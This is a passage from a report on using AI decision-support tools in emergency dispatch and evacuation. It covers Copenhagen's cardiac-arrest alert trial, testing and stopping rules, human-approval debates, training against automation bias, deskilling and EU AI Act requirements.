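Because of downtime, Copenhagen's software processed only 74.7% of calls during the trial. It did not process the other 57,081, about 117 a day. At the usual rate, about 375 of those callers were probably reporting a cardiac arrest.

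During the trial, dispatchers who saw no alert could not tell whether the software had found nothing, its alert had been hidden as part of the trial, or the software was not running. Hiding this was reasonable in a trial, but in daily use a dispatcher who has come to expect alerts may take their absence as reassurance. The screen must therefore show whether the tool is working on the current call.

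The fallback is usually the procedure staff followed before the tool arrived, kept complete and up to date. An agency that has shortened its script or cut a post because the software was doing part of the work no longer has that fallback. In Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Justin Kates, a business continuity adviser, and Emily Martuscello, who directs emergency management in Nashua, New Hampshire, urge managers to keep the ability to do each task by hand or by another method.

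Disasters make these tools more likely to fail. In the inventory by Jensen and colleagues, 78% of products stop working without a continuous connection, 11% tolerate brief interruptions and 10% can work fully offline. Most products also run on the vendor's servers, which may be overloaded or in the path of the same storm, so they can fail even when the local connection is good. Jensen and colleagues suggest asking vendors how much uptime they guarantee, whether their servers are spread over several regions, and what happens if the connection drops for ten minutes or for a day.

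A map that has stopped updating can look exactly like a current one, so the failure is harder to notice than a blank screen. Jensen and colleagues found that 44% of products depend on users to keep supplying data, such as incident records or camera feeds. This work is unlikely to get lighter in a crisis. Every output should therefore show the time of its newest data, and the protocol should set a maximum data age beyond which staff treat the tool as out of service.

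### Testing silently, then in stages

In a silent test, the tool runs on live cases without showing staff its output, and the agency compares that output with what happened. Copenhagen's control group was in effect a silent test. The test cannot harm a caller through bad advice, and it shows whether the vendor's figures hold locally.

Measuring a tool's sensitivity takes a long time when the emergency is rare. An agency needs roughly 200 real cases to measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 percentage points either way. Copenhagen's software processed about 69 cardiac arrests a month, so collecting that many cases would have taken about three months. A centre a tenth of the size would need well over two years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Small centres would do better to pool their calls in one test, if someone can link the calls to hospital or registry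 records.

Good results from a silent run justify only a limited start, since they cannot show how staff will react to the advice. The next stage might show the advice to one shift, then to the whole room, with a named person approving each step based on evidence specified beforehand. NASEMSO also recommends closely monitored pilots before wider use. A silent run of an evacuation tool may produce only a handful of relevant cases in a whole fire season, so exercises have to supply the rest.

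The agency should set a rule for stopping the tool before the first live alert, because people who have spent a year introducing a system will find reasons to give it more time. One serious miss that staff can trace to the tool might be enough to pause it. To detect gradual decline, the agency needs a numerical threshold. Suppose that 18% of alerts were real in testing, and that the agency reviews every batch of 100 and counts fewer than ten real alerts as a failure. If the tool still performs as it did in testing, a batch would fail by chance only about once in a hundred. At eleven alerts a day, though, the agency would review about 40 batches a year, so a tool that had not declined would have roughly a one-in-three chance of failing at least once. A failed batch should therefore pause the tool and start an inquiry, and only a confirmed fault or a second failed batch should end its use.

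### Who should have the last word?

The level of automation is how much the software does before a person has to act. People in the field disagree about whether software should ever act without a person's approval.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows a score or forecast | Decides what to do | Fire-spread map |
| Recommend | Proposes an action | Approves it before anything happens | Swedish risk scores |
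| Act unless stopped | Starts the action after a short delay | May veto it | Ambulance leaves in ten seconds unless the dispatcher cancels (hypothetical) |
| Act, then report | Acts at once | Reviews or reverses it afterwards | Earthquake early warning |

Many officials want a person to approve every consequential action. As the Seattle council examined the city's use of AI on medical calls, councilmember Rob Saka said, "Humans must be in the loop, remain in the loop, end to end" (KIRO 7, *‘Humans must be in the loop’*, 2026). The best argument for this view is that people have information the software lacks. An approver can also be asked to explain the decision, and the public seems to care whether a person answers 911 calls. Axios reported that when a newspaper wrongly said AI was replacing New Orleans' 911 staff, worried residents called the mayor's office and council members.

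Kates and Martuscello describe what could happen without such control. In their imagined flood, a forecasting system sends warnings straight to people's phones and a navigation app reroutes traffic while officials are still gathering to assess the situation. Residents leave on routes that nobody has checked. Yet people in the flooded streets might welcome the early warning, and the scenario is at least as good an argument for coordinating with such systems as for delaying them.

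The case for automatic action is strongest in earthquake early warning. Sensors near the source detect the fast, weak waves, and software sends a warning that can arrive before the slower, damaging ones. People usually get seconds, or at best tens of seconds. If a duty officer took half a minute to approve each warning, many would arrive after the shaking, so the systems slow trains and alert phones automatically. Most of them use conventional seismology rather than machine learning, but they raise the same question of who authorises the action. There is little time even for a veto. People exercise control beforehand, by choosing the warning threshold and the permitted actions, and afterwards, by cancelling warnings. This is tolerable largely because the actions can be reversed. For example, a train that slowed unnecessarily can speed up again.

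Cardiac arrest alerts fall in between. A service could send an ambulance automatically on an alert while the dispatcher keeps questioning the caller and cancels it if the patient is talking. In Copenhagen, this might have sent help about 20 seconds earlier in many calls, and sent it to some patients whose arrests dispatchers missed. It would also have sent many ambulances unnecessarily, though quick cancellation would shorten those trips. The caller would still depend on the dispatcher for CPR instructions. Nobody has tested this arrangement in a trial.

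Ben Green of the University of Michigan criticizes the requirement for human approval itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. In his view, requiring a human signature makes a poor tool look safe, so agencies adopt software they would otherwise have rejected, and blame for its errors shifts to the person who signed. The dispatch evidence gives this some support. Swedish dispatchers probably lowered accuracy when they overrode their tool, and a dispatcher who has only a few seconds and sees no reasons for a recommendation cannot examine it closely.

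Defenders of human approval can answer that weak oversight should be improved. An agency can test its overseers by inserting known errors in exercises and counting how many of their overrides were right, and it can give them enough time and information to disagree with the tool. This is a good answer where an agency has taken these steps, but few seem to have done so. Defenders can also reply that a distracted human is better than none, but they are then assuming that the agency has to use the tool. Green would make agencies justify the tool first and show that the proposed oversight works.

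If the log shows that the approver accepts practically every recommendation within two seconds, the approval step is automatic, whatever it is called in the protocol, and the tool should have to meet the standard for acting alone. That standard depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person would have time to notice it. By those criteria, it is easy to defend letting a tool question a caller automatically, but hard today to defend letting it order an evacuation.

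Karl Fasold, who directs OPCD, told Axios that if AI "messes up" on a non-emergency line, "it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience", whereas on 911 somebody could die. But people also call non-emergency lines to report emergencies.

### AI agents on non-emergency lines

The Salt Lake Valley centre in Utah takes about 850,000 calls a year, and 600,000 of them are non-emergency. Officials say about 70% of the non-emergency calls are routine questions, such as office hours. An AI agent was due to start answering them on 4 December 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. San Diego County has put one on a line that gets up to 400,000 calls a year, Government Technology reported. In Canada, Peel Regional Police announced another for about 300,000 calls a year in *Peel Police Introduce AI Tool to Improve Non-Emergency Call Handling*.

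The main protocol for an AI agent that answers non-emergency calls is its transfer rule, which sets when a caller must be passed to a human. In Sparks, Nevada, dispatchers helped write the rules, and the police department tested them for four months and adjusted them after test calls, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*. Involving dispatchers is sensible because they know how people describe an emergency without using the word.

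Ivan Whitaker, the Salt Lake centre's executive director, told KSL that the agent is "set very sensitive" to emergencies. The threshold formula supports this setting. A needless transfer takes only a minute or two of a dispatcher's time, while someone may die if an emergency is missed, so the agent should transfer a call at almost any hint of an emergency. The centre can also handle the needless transfers. If the agent needlessly transferred one routine call in ten, dispatchers would take 42,000 extra calls a year, and the agent would still handle 378,000.

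Missed emergencies are harder to count. Suppose one in a thousand of the 600,000 callers has a real emergency and the agent recognises 98% of them. It would miss 12 a year, which would be easy to overlook among hundreds of thousands of calls that went well. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reported that Lake County's agent handled 35,000 calls within months, but a call total does not help a centre find the misses. To find them, a centre can look for callers who dialled 911 soon after speaking to the agent, compare the agent's calls with ambulance records, and have dispatchers listen to a random sample.

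The rule must also cover callers who say very little. Silence, screaming, a request for a person, or two failed attempts to understand an answer should each trigger a transfer. Callers the agent flags should join the 911 queue, because sending them to the back of the non-emergency queue would defeat the purpose of the transfer.

A union representing dispatchers in Onondaga County, New York, has sued over an AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls, arguing that state law forbids transferring government employees' work to AI software, according to Police1's *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls* (2026). A New York State Assembly bill, *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), would stop state agency hotlines from relying exclusively on automated answering.

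### A model protocol for evacuating a zone

This model is for an American county where the incident commander recommends evacuations and the sheriff orders them. The times are illustrative and untested.

| Step | Who | Action | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Fire-spread tool | Alerts the analyst when the estimated chance of fire reaching a zone within three hours passes the level that the sheriff and fire chief have set for a warning or an order. The tool never contacts the public. | – |
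| 2. Receive | Duty fire analyst; deputy: planning chief | Read the zone, suggested action and age of the data to the incident commander, who repeats them back. | 2 minutes |
| 3. Call neighbours | Operations centre duty officer | If the zone or its exit roads touch the county line, phone the neighbouring duty officer now, before any decision. Share the fire's position, wind, proposed action and roads. | Alongside steps 2–4 |
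| 4. Check | Analyst | Compare the fire's position and wind with field reports. Ask about spot fires ahead of the front. Confirm an open exit road. Report anything unchecked and continue. | 5 minutes |
| 5. Decide | Incident commander; sheriff's duty commander for orders | Accept, change or reject the suggestion. Give one reason. | 3 minutes |
| 6. Escalate | Dispatch supervisor | If there is no decision ten minutes after the trigger, call the sheriff's duty commander, who decides. | 10 minutes after step 1 |
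| 7. Send | Alerting officer; deputy: dispatch supervisor | Send the prepared message for that zone and confirm that it arrived. Deputies start going door to door. | 5 minutes |
| 8. Disagreement with neighbour | Both commanders | Each decides for its own side and does not wait for the other's tool to agree. If only one side evacuates, the other warns its adjoining zones and keeps the shared road open or names another. | Before step 7, without delaying it |
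| 9. Record | Analyst | Save the forecast, checks, decision, reason, times and calls to neighbours. | End of shift |
| 10. Tool failure | Analyst | If the tool is down or its data are over 30 minutes old, announce "tool out of service". Use the paper zone map and agreed trigger points, such as the fire crossing a named ridge. | At once |
| 11. Suspend | Emergency manager | Stop using the tool if it misses a zone that burns or contradicts field reports twice in one incident. Review it before reinstating it. | Same day |

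The protocol leaves commanders free to evacuate a zone that the tool has not flagged. Without that freedom, people would start waiting for the software to flag a zone before acting.

The limits allow ten minutes for a decision that took about 42 minutes during the Eaton fire, and five minutes for a message that took 25. Meeting the first limit depends on drawing the zones and agreeing on the thresholds beforehand. Meeting the second depends on prepared messages and working alert equipment, which a forecasting tool doesn't provide. A county should time itself in an exercise before adopting either limit.

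Neighbouring counties often use different tools, so their duty officers should exchange facts and proposed actions rather than scores. One product's 60% may refer to the next three hours and another's "high" to the next twelve, and both may be uncalibrated. Two tools that agree may be using the same wind forecast, so their agreement may add little. If they disagree, comparing the wind data and fire position each tool used will often show why, and a recent field report can settle which is right.

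Few products could do this coordination for the counties, and the practitioners Barr and colleagues consulted complained that separate systems leave gaps in communication and data sharing. The counties therefore need a written agreement that lists the border zones, shared roads and duty numbers, and they need to practise the phone call. The agreement should also require each county to tell the other when it changes its tool or threshold, because its neighbour may otherwise misread a sudden run of warnings.

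A county with one emergency manager cannot fill all these posts. It could name a state duty officer or a larger neighbouring county as the analyst's deputy, and rely on the trigger points in step 10 if nobody can check the forecast. In Britain, the recommendation would go to the commanders of each service at the same time, and one of them would be responsible for asking the others to answer within the time limit.

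## What should responders and officials be trained to do?

Responders and officials need to learn to recognise when an AI tool is wrong, to overrule it in time and to do the job without it. Most AI courses on offer in 2026 don't teach these skills. They usually cover what AI is or how to use a chatbot, and few providers say how they test skill. Experiments suggest that people check a tool more carefully once they have seen it fail, but the evidence comes from aviation, process control and medicine rather than emergency response.

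### Skills for each role

A protocol can require a dispatcher to question an alert within ten seconds, but the dispatcher still has to know what to ask. The skills below are based on failures documented in trials and disaster reviews, and the tests are suggestions.

| Role | Skill | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Read an alert while still listening; know what the tool tends to miss; override it within seconds | Recorded calls with planted errors, against the clock |
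| Ambulance or fire crew | Treat an AI-assigned label as something to check on arrival; report corrections | A simulated patient who doesn't match the dispatch notes |
| Supervisor | Track misses, false alerts and the share of overrides that proved right | A month of logs with a fault hidden in it |
| Incident commander | Question a forecast and decide without waiting for certainty | A forecast that contradicts a field report |
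| Elected official | Ask what each possible mistake would cost; give reasons in plain words | A mock press conference after a bad outcome |
| Buyer or technical specialist | Recalculate a vendor's figures for local conditions; run a silent test | A real sales brochure to take apart |

Dispatchers need to know a tool's common mistakes more than they need to know how a neural network works. In Copenhagen, for example, the absence of an alert was poor evidence that the patient's heart was beating when the caller reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier. Dispatchers also need to practice overriding the tool, because someone who has to hunt through a menu while somebody is screaming will probably leave the tool's answer in place.

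Supervisors have to learn that individual dispatchers' scores are unreliable because they rest on so few cases. If 60 dispatchers shared Copenhagen's eleven alerts a day, each would see about 67 a year, of which only about 12 would be real cardiac arrests. Missing one would lower a dispatcher's score by eight percentage points. Comparing whole shifts, or the same dispatch room before and after a software update, makes more sense.

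Ordinary quality checks will find few of the cases that an AI tool misses. The Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency's *911 Training, Certification, and Quality Assurance/Quality Improvement Requirements* (2026) sets a standard of reviewing 2% of cases. A random 2% of Copenhagen's calls would have included about three of the 167 cardiac arrests that the software missed in 16 months. Supervisors therefore need to know how to start from hospital or registry records and trace missed cases back to the calls.

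Memorising a few questions can help an incident commander considerably. Besides the protocol's checks, such as the age of the wind data, a commander could ask how the last forecast compared with what burned. The most useful question may be "What would we do if we didn't have this map?", because it makes the team form its own view. Elected officials need the same questions, and they also need to be able to explain an order without using the software as an excuse, because "The model recommended it" doesn't explain why residents had to leave.

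Buyers should be able to spot a meaningless accuracy figure. Suppose a vendor advertises 95% accuracy at detecting an emergency that occurs in 1% of calls. A tool that never raised an alert would be more accurate, at 99%. Buyers know most of the statistics the job requires if they can explain this to a purchasing committee and then ask for sensitivity, specificity and results from live calls.

### What courses exist in 2026?

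The main American guidelines for training new dispatchers barely touch on AI. The National 911 Program's *Recommended Minimum Guidelines for Initial Public Safety Telecommunicator Training* (2026) took a working group three years to revise, and APCO International and several other professional bodies endorse them. Their lists of topics include "Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)" twice, once under technology and once under call processing, but the guidelines do not specify what to teach about it, for how long or how to test it. Entry-level training generally lasts at least 40 hours and must also cover radio procedure, negligence law, suicidal callers and many other topics. AI is not among the suggested topics for continuing education, though "Technology Updates" could include it.

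Unlike the voluntary guidelines, Pennsylvania's rules are binding, and they are a better model for assessment even though their topic lists for trainees and call-takers do not name AI. They require trainees to demonstrate practical skill on the equipment they will use and to learn backup procedures. A centre could reasonably apply both requirements to an AI tool without waiting for a new standard.

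Private courses fill some of the gap for dispatchers. Kim Turner's *AI in 9-1-1* is a four-hour online course for dispatchers, supervisors and managers. It distinguishes information a system has looked up from information software has estimated, and it covers automation bias, complacency and the loss of skill. Participants learn a four-step check (source, accuracy, verify, evaluate), then practise overriding the AI and documenting why. Their exercises and a final scenario are marked against a rubric. This is close to what dispatchers need, but the provider publishes no results showing that graduates make better decisions. The four-step check may also take too long on a cardiac arrest call in which the AI's alert saves 20 seconds.

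The Kim Turner Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence in 9-1-1* is a free course of about three hours that is useful to buyers. It teaches staff to test vendors' claims, recognise how AI systems fail and plan for working when a system is degraded. APCO International lists an on-demand webinar, worth one credit, on guiding teams through the adoption of AI.

FEMA's *Independent Study Program Course Brochure* (September 2026) describes the agency's free online courses, which range from livestock in disasters to flood insurance maps. None is about AI, though some teach relevant skills. A hurricane preparedness course of roughly ten hours explains how forecasters predict a storm's behaviour, and a one-hour course introduces senior officials to their role in an emergency. Students pass by scoring 75% on an online exam. The brochure does not cover FEMA's classroom teaching. The *Course Catalog* of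 the FEMA-funded National Disaster Preparedness Training Center at the University of Hawaii lists 22 courses, including ones on evacuation planning and damage assessment, but no title mentions AI.

Some states have gone further, mostly by teaching people to use chatbots. Oklahoma's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Emergency Management Practices* is a two-day beginners' course in which participants use ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot or Gemini to work on their own plans, grant applications and exercises. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Emergency Managers* is a one-day version. *Leveraging AI for Emergency Management* (2025), from Louisiana's emergency management office (GOHSEP), took eight hours over two half-days and covered common models, their uses, ethics and ways to fit AI into existing systems. These courses are needed because staff already use chatbots through personal accounts,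 but learning to draft a situation report with a chatbot does not teach someone to question a flood forecast.

Public Sector Network's commercial course *AI in Emergency Management* is aimed more directly at incident controllers and duty officers. Its stated outcomes include choosing low-risk uses of AI and improving situational awareness.

European civil protection schools publish even less detail. *AI as a new frontier in disaster risk management*, from the European Union's civil protection network, the UCP Knowledge Network, describes how ENSOSP, the French national school for fire officers, is exploring ways AI could improve training and preparedness. The school trains 31,000 professional and volunteer officers. Its representative, Quentin Brot, says AI "cannot replace professional judgement", and the school warns that AI outputs could add to responders' workload if they are hard to interpret.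 The account contains no syllabus, course hours or test.

| Course | Length | Published test of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Turner | 4 hours online | Exercises and a scenario, marked by rubric |
| The Kim Turner Foundation | About 3 hours online | None |
| APCO International webinar | 1 credit | None |
| Oklahoma | 1 or 2 days | None |
| GOHSEP | 8 hours | None |
| ENSOSP | Not published | None |
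| Markle Foundation (planned) | Not published | None |

The Markle Foundation is planning the most ambitious training programme for emergency managers. It would offer short modules, taught online or at the conferences and association meetings that managers already attend. Possible topics include language models, prompt design, checking outputs, data handling and privacy, and more advanced sessions could cover evaluating vendors and preparing an organisation. The foundation argues that existing training is either aimed at a general audience or focused on how to operate a product, and that it covers too little about governance and procurement. The courses in Oklahoma and Louisiana partly support this view.

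Its companion Playbook will divide adoption into seven stages: prepare, scan, plan, commit, exercise, expand and integrate. Staff train on specific tasks in the fifth stage, when the agency tries the tool in a controlled setting. That timing suits users, but buyers need training earlier because they assess products in the third stage and commit money in the fourth. An agency should therefore send its buyers to the vendor-evaluation sessions first. The foundation also plans pilots with a small group of agencies, which should produce training guides and review procedures that others can adapt. It held its launch summit in September 2026. Its August plan sets no course hours and describes no assessment, so it is too early to know whether the programme will test people's ability to catch a bad recommendation or only record their attendance.

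### Does training change how people rely on a tool?

Seeing a tool fail during training seems to make people check it more. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. Some saw the software give wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it could be wrong. In the test that followed, those who had seen the failures looked up significantly more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Because the experiment had so few participants, it provides much stronger evidence of increased checking than of fewer mistakes.

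Explaining automation bias to trainees may also help, but apparently with only one of the two kinds of error it causes. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs and individuals who used automated aids in a simulated cockpit. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but it did not reduce the number of problems they missed when the automation gave no warning. Working in pairs reduced neither error, which is discouraging for any protocol that relies on a second person. A dispatcher could make the second kind of error by missing a cardiac arrest that the software does not flag, so training should include many such cases.

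Longer general courses do not remove the bias either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan access to ChatGPT's advice on six cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, which is five times the length of the longest dispatch course described above. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). The trial had no untrained group, so the gap might have been wider without the course.

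An agency should be wary of training people only on examples in which the tool is right. The radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions in a row went on to accept many wrong ones, and a vendor's demonstration tends to show a similar run of correct suggestions. Too many errors, however, could teach staff to ignore a good tool. A realistic error rate also makes training slow. If a tool is wrong in one case out of 20, a trainee has to work through 100 cases to see five errors. A practical compromise is to plant errors in perhaps a quarter of the training cases, tell trainees that this is far more than they will see at work, and give them the tool's actual local error figures.

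A dispatch service could test this approach by randomly assigning staff to training with or without planted failures, then giving both groups the same recorded calls.

### A tabletop exercise in three stages

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an emergency as it develops, and officials discuss what they would do. This one takes about three hours and tests the model evacuation protocol, which allows at most ten minutes from the tool's alert to a decision. The players are an incident commander, a fire analyst, the sheriff's duty commander, an alerting officer and an elected county official. The county, the fire and the figures are invented.

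**The AI is right.** At 2:00 p.m. in the scenario, the fire-spread tool estimates a 70% chance that the fire will reach Zone 4 within three hours, above the 40% at which the county has agreed to evacuate. The wind data are ten minutes old, an engine crew reports the fire where the map shows it, and one exit road is open. The commander should recommend evacuation, and the sheriff's duty commander should order it. A team that agrees without asking about the wind or the road has made the right decision but has not followed the protocol. Evaluators should record this, because the same habit will cause the team serious trouble in the next stage.

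**The AI is wrong.** By 4:00 p.m. the tool has fresh data and gives Zone 7 a 5% chance, well below the level for a warning. The facilitator then hands the analyst a radio message in which a captain reports two roofs alight in Zone 7, probably from embers. The tool's forecast doesn't change, because it models only the main front. The team should evacuate Zone 7 based on the captain's report and record that it acted without a recommendation from the tool. Evaluators follow the message as closely as the decision, because it can get lost between the analyst and the commander.

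**The AI is unavailable.** At 5:10 p.m. the connection fails, but the last map stays on the screen and looks normal except that the time in the corner has stopped. Under the protocol, the analyst must declare the tool out of service once its data are more than 30 minutes old, so the announcement is due just after 5:40. At 5:50 a crew reports that the fire has crossed the ridge that triggers the evacuation of Zone 9 under the paper plan. The team should order that evacuation within ten minutes, without using the map.

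| | AI right | AI wrong | AI unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to measure | From alert to order | From radio message to order | From frozen map to announcement; from ridge report to order |
| Checks to score | Data age, field reports, exit road | Whether anyone asked about embers before the message came | Whether the team found the paper map and trigger points |
| Serious failure | Waiting for certainty | Leaving Zone 7 because the tool rated it safe | Citing the old forecast after 5:40 |
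| Record to inspect | Decision and reason | Reason for acting without a recommendation | Time at which the tool went out of service |

After each stage, the elected official has one minute to explain the decision to an evaluator playing a reporter. Evaluators score whether the explanation mentions the fire, the road and the people at risk, or only the software.

The facilitator should change the order of the stages between teams, because teams will tell each other that the second forecast is the bad one. Each player should write down a decision before seeing the tool's output, so that evaluators can tell whether the output changed it. FEMA's online course on evaluating exercises takes about three hours and would prepare a new evaluator for the general part of the job, but not for judging reliance on AI.

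The result of one exercise is weak evidence of how a team will perform next time. A commander who follows bad advice 30% of the time has a 70% chance of catching a single planted error and a 34% chance of catching three in a row. For commanders, the debriefing is probably more useful than the score. Dispatchers can work through 40 short recordings in an afternoon, ten of them with planted errors. That is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rank individuals.

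### Do people lose the skill to work without AI?

Some evidence suggests that they do, and the most direct comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They looked only at examinations that doctors performed without the software. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

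These were experienced doctors, and the decline appeared within months. But the study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed along with the technology. A decline this fast could also mean that the doctors had become less vigilant without the software, rather than that they had forgotten what a growth looks like. Vigilance might return sooner than knowledge would, but the cause makes little difference to a patient examined in the meantime.

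Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Pilots who seldom flew by hand could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The equivalent in dispatch would be a call-taker who can still type and code a call quickly but has become slower to suspect a cardiac arrest.

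Neither dispatch trial measured dispatchers' unaided skill before and after using the tool. In Copenhagen, months of alerts may even have improved dispatchers' own judgment. People might learn from a tool that draws their attention to cases they would have missed, provided they find out how each case turned out.

Regular practice without the tool is the usual proposal for preventing this loss. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The proposal is plausible, but the pilots Casner and colleagues studied seemed to keep their mental skills to the extent that they stayed actively engaged while the automation flew. Practice should therefore require dispatchers to exercise judgment, because filling in the paper form once a year will maintain only their skill with the form.

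Practice also takes paid time. If a centre's 30 dispatchers each spend an hour a month practising on recordings without the tool, that adds up to 360 paid hours a year, about a fifth of a full-time post. Switching the tool off during live work needs no extra hours, but it exposes patients to more errors. In Sweden, it would mean about one more wrong choice in every 17.

A two-hour drill each month and one four-hour tabletop exercise a year would take 28 hours of a one-person emergency management agency's time. If each hour takes another two to prepare, the total is 84 hours, or about two working weeks, while grant work and phone calls pile up. The employee also can't plant errors in a drill and then be surprised by them. Greenberg and Anderson note that nearly a quarter of local agencies have no dedicated emergency management staff, so even this schedule is unrealistic for them.

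Neighbouring counties could write exercises for each other, or a state office could write one and run it for a dozen counties by video. Emergency managers can also practise alone at almost no cost. Before opening the fire-spread map, the manager marks on paper where the fire will probably be by nightfall, then compares that estimate with the map. This takes two minutes and keeps managers using their own judgment.

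Skill loss is probably not the main danger for such an agency. A manager who orders one evacuation in ten years has little chance to build the skill a tool might erode, and needs the exercises with or without AI.

### Can AI run the training?

AI can make exercises easier to design. Emergency managers told Markle's researchers that designing them is a persistent burden, and they listed exercise development and training among the promising uses for AI. A manager can give a language model the county's evacuation plan and ask for a scenario, a timed series of messages and a scoring sheet. Someone who knows the county then has to check the result, because it may include a bridge that doesn't exist or a helicopter that the volunteer fire department doesn't have. If the plan is confidential, it should go only into a system that the agency has approved.

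A model also tends to write the disasters described in its training material, and may leave out the kinds of failure it would fail to predict as an adviser. The errors in the three-stage exercise should therefore come from real incident reviews and the tool's own logs, though the model can write the radio traffic around them.

Simulated callers suit dispatch training particularly well. FirstNet's *Enhancing emergency communications resiliency and effectiveness through AI* describes a project by George Mason University and Fairfax County, Virginia, funded by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Trainees talk to a voicebot that plays a 911 caller, and a dashboard tracks their performance for instructors. *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, reports that Mike Brewer, deputy director of Jefferson County's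 dispatch centre in Colorado, credits AI with improving training through virtual scenarios. Neither source reports whether trainees later handled real calls better.

A voicebot can repeat the same rare emergency to every trainee at any hour, and the instructor knows in advance what is wrong with the patient. Instructors can therefore score exactly how often a trainee rejects good advice and accepts bad advice, which is difficult on live calls. They could also vary one detail at a time, such as whether the caller describes the patient's gasping as normal breathing.

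Simulated callers may be too easy to deal with, and trainees who practise only with cooperative callers could come to expect them. Centres can reduce this risk by building scenarios from recordings of difficult calls, with names and addresses removed, and by having experienced dispatchers play some of the callers.

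## What do laws and government rules require before an agency uses such a tool?

As of December 2026, a US federal agency must do more before using an AI call-triage tool than a European dispatch centre must, and a US county may have no AI-specific rules to follow. The European Union has written the most detailed requirements but has postponed most of them until December 2027.

### What counts as high-risk in the European Union

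The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed by use in Annex III. Point 5(d) of that annex covers AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical help, or to set priorities among those dispatches. It also covers emergency patient triage. Legislators included these uses because a mistake can endanger someone's life, health or property.

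The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the EU's executive interprets the list. A system's intended purpose determines its class, so leaving the final decision to a dispatcher does not take a tool out of the high-risk category. This matters because vendors describe almost everything they sell to dispatch centres as decision support. Human oversight is instead one of the duties that come with the high-risk label.

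A provider can also claim a narrower exemption if its system performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a human assessment, improves work a person has already finished, or detects departures from past decision patterns. The system must not profile people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register the system.

The examples below come from the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page that accompanies the draft.

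| Tool | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | Helps classify the call |
| Flags urgent calls waiting in a queue | High-risk | Sorts calls, even though a person decides |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) | Does not evaluate the call |
| Models wildfire spread or flood-prone areas | Outside point 5(d) | No link to dispatching |
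| Predicts a wildfire and clearly recommends where to allocate crews | High-risk | Helps decide where crews go |
| Interprets weather risk so that officials can position crews in advance | Exempt | Preparatory; analysts and a commander confirm it |
| Shows a commander where casualties are | Exempt | Arranges facts without ranking patients |

The first row describes Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software almost exactly. Most hazard forecasts fall outside the category, as do simulators for training responders.

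A small difference in function can determine whether a tool is classed as high-risk. Software is in that category if it suggests a cardiac arrest based on the words "not breathing", but not if it only picks out those words in a transcript. A vendor cannot avoid the label by selling the two functions as separate modules, because the European Commission would assess modules that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system.

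The draft has no example of a tool that advises officials to evacuate a neighbourhood. Such a tool probably falls outside point 5(d) unless it also proposes where to send crews, since telling residents to leave is not dispatching a service. If so, software that flags a single call would face stricter requirements than software that recommends moving ten thousand people. It is also unclear whether point 5(d) covers damage maps. A map for insurance inspectors is clearly outside, but one that shows search teams which street to visit first comes close to setting priorities for a rescue service.

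Under the Act, an agency also takes on the provider's duties if it uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a fire service that used a general chatbot to rank emergency calls could become responsible for documentation and testing that only the chatbot's developer is equipped to do.

The guidelines are not law and are still a draft. Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, says that regulators will nevertheless use them as a starting point and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

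### What providers and deployers will have to do

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Providers of emergency-call tools check their own compliance, since among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum sensitivity, so a dispatch service still has to decide how many missed cardiac arrests it can accept.

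The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act names automation bias and requires a design that helps users stay aware of it, but the simulated cockpit experiment suggested that awareness alone may not be enough to prevent it.

The deployer, in this case the dispatch service, has its own duties:

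- It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in doing it.
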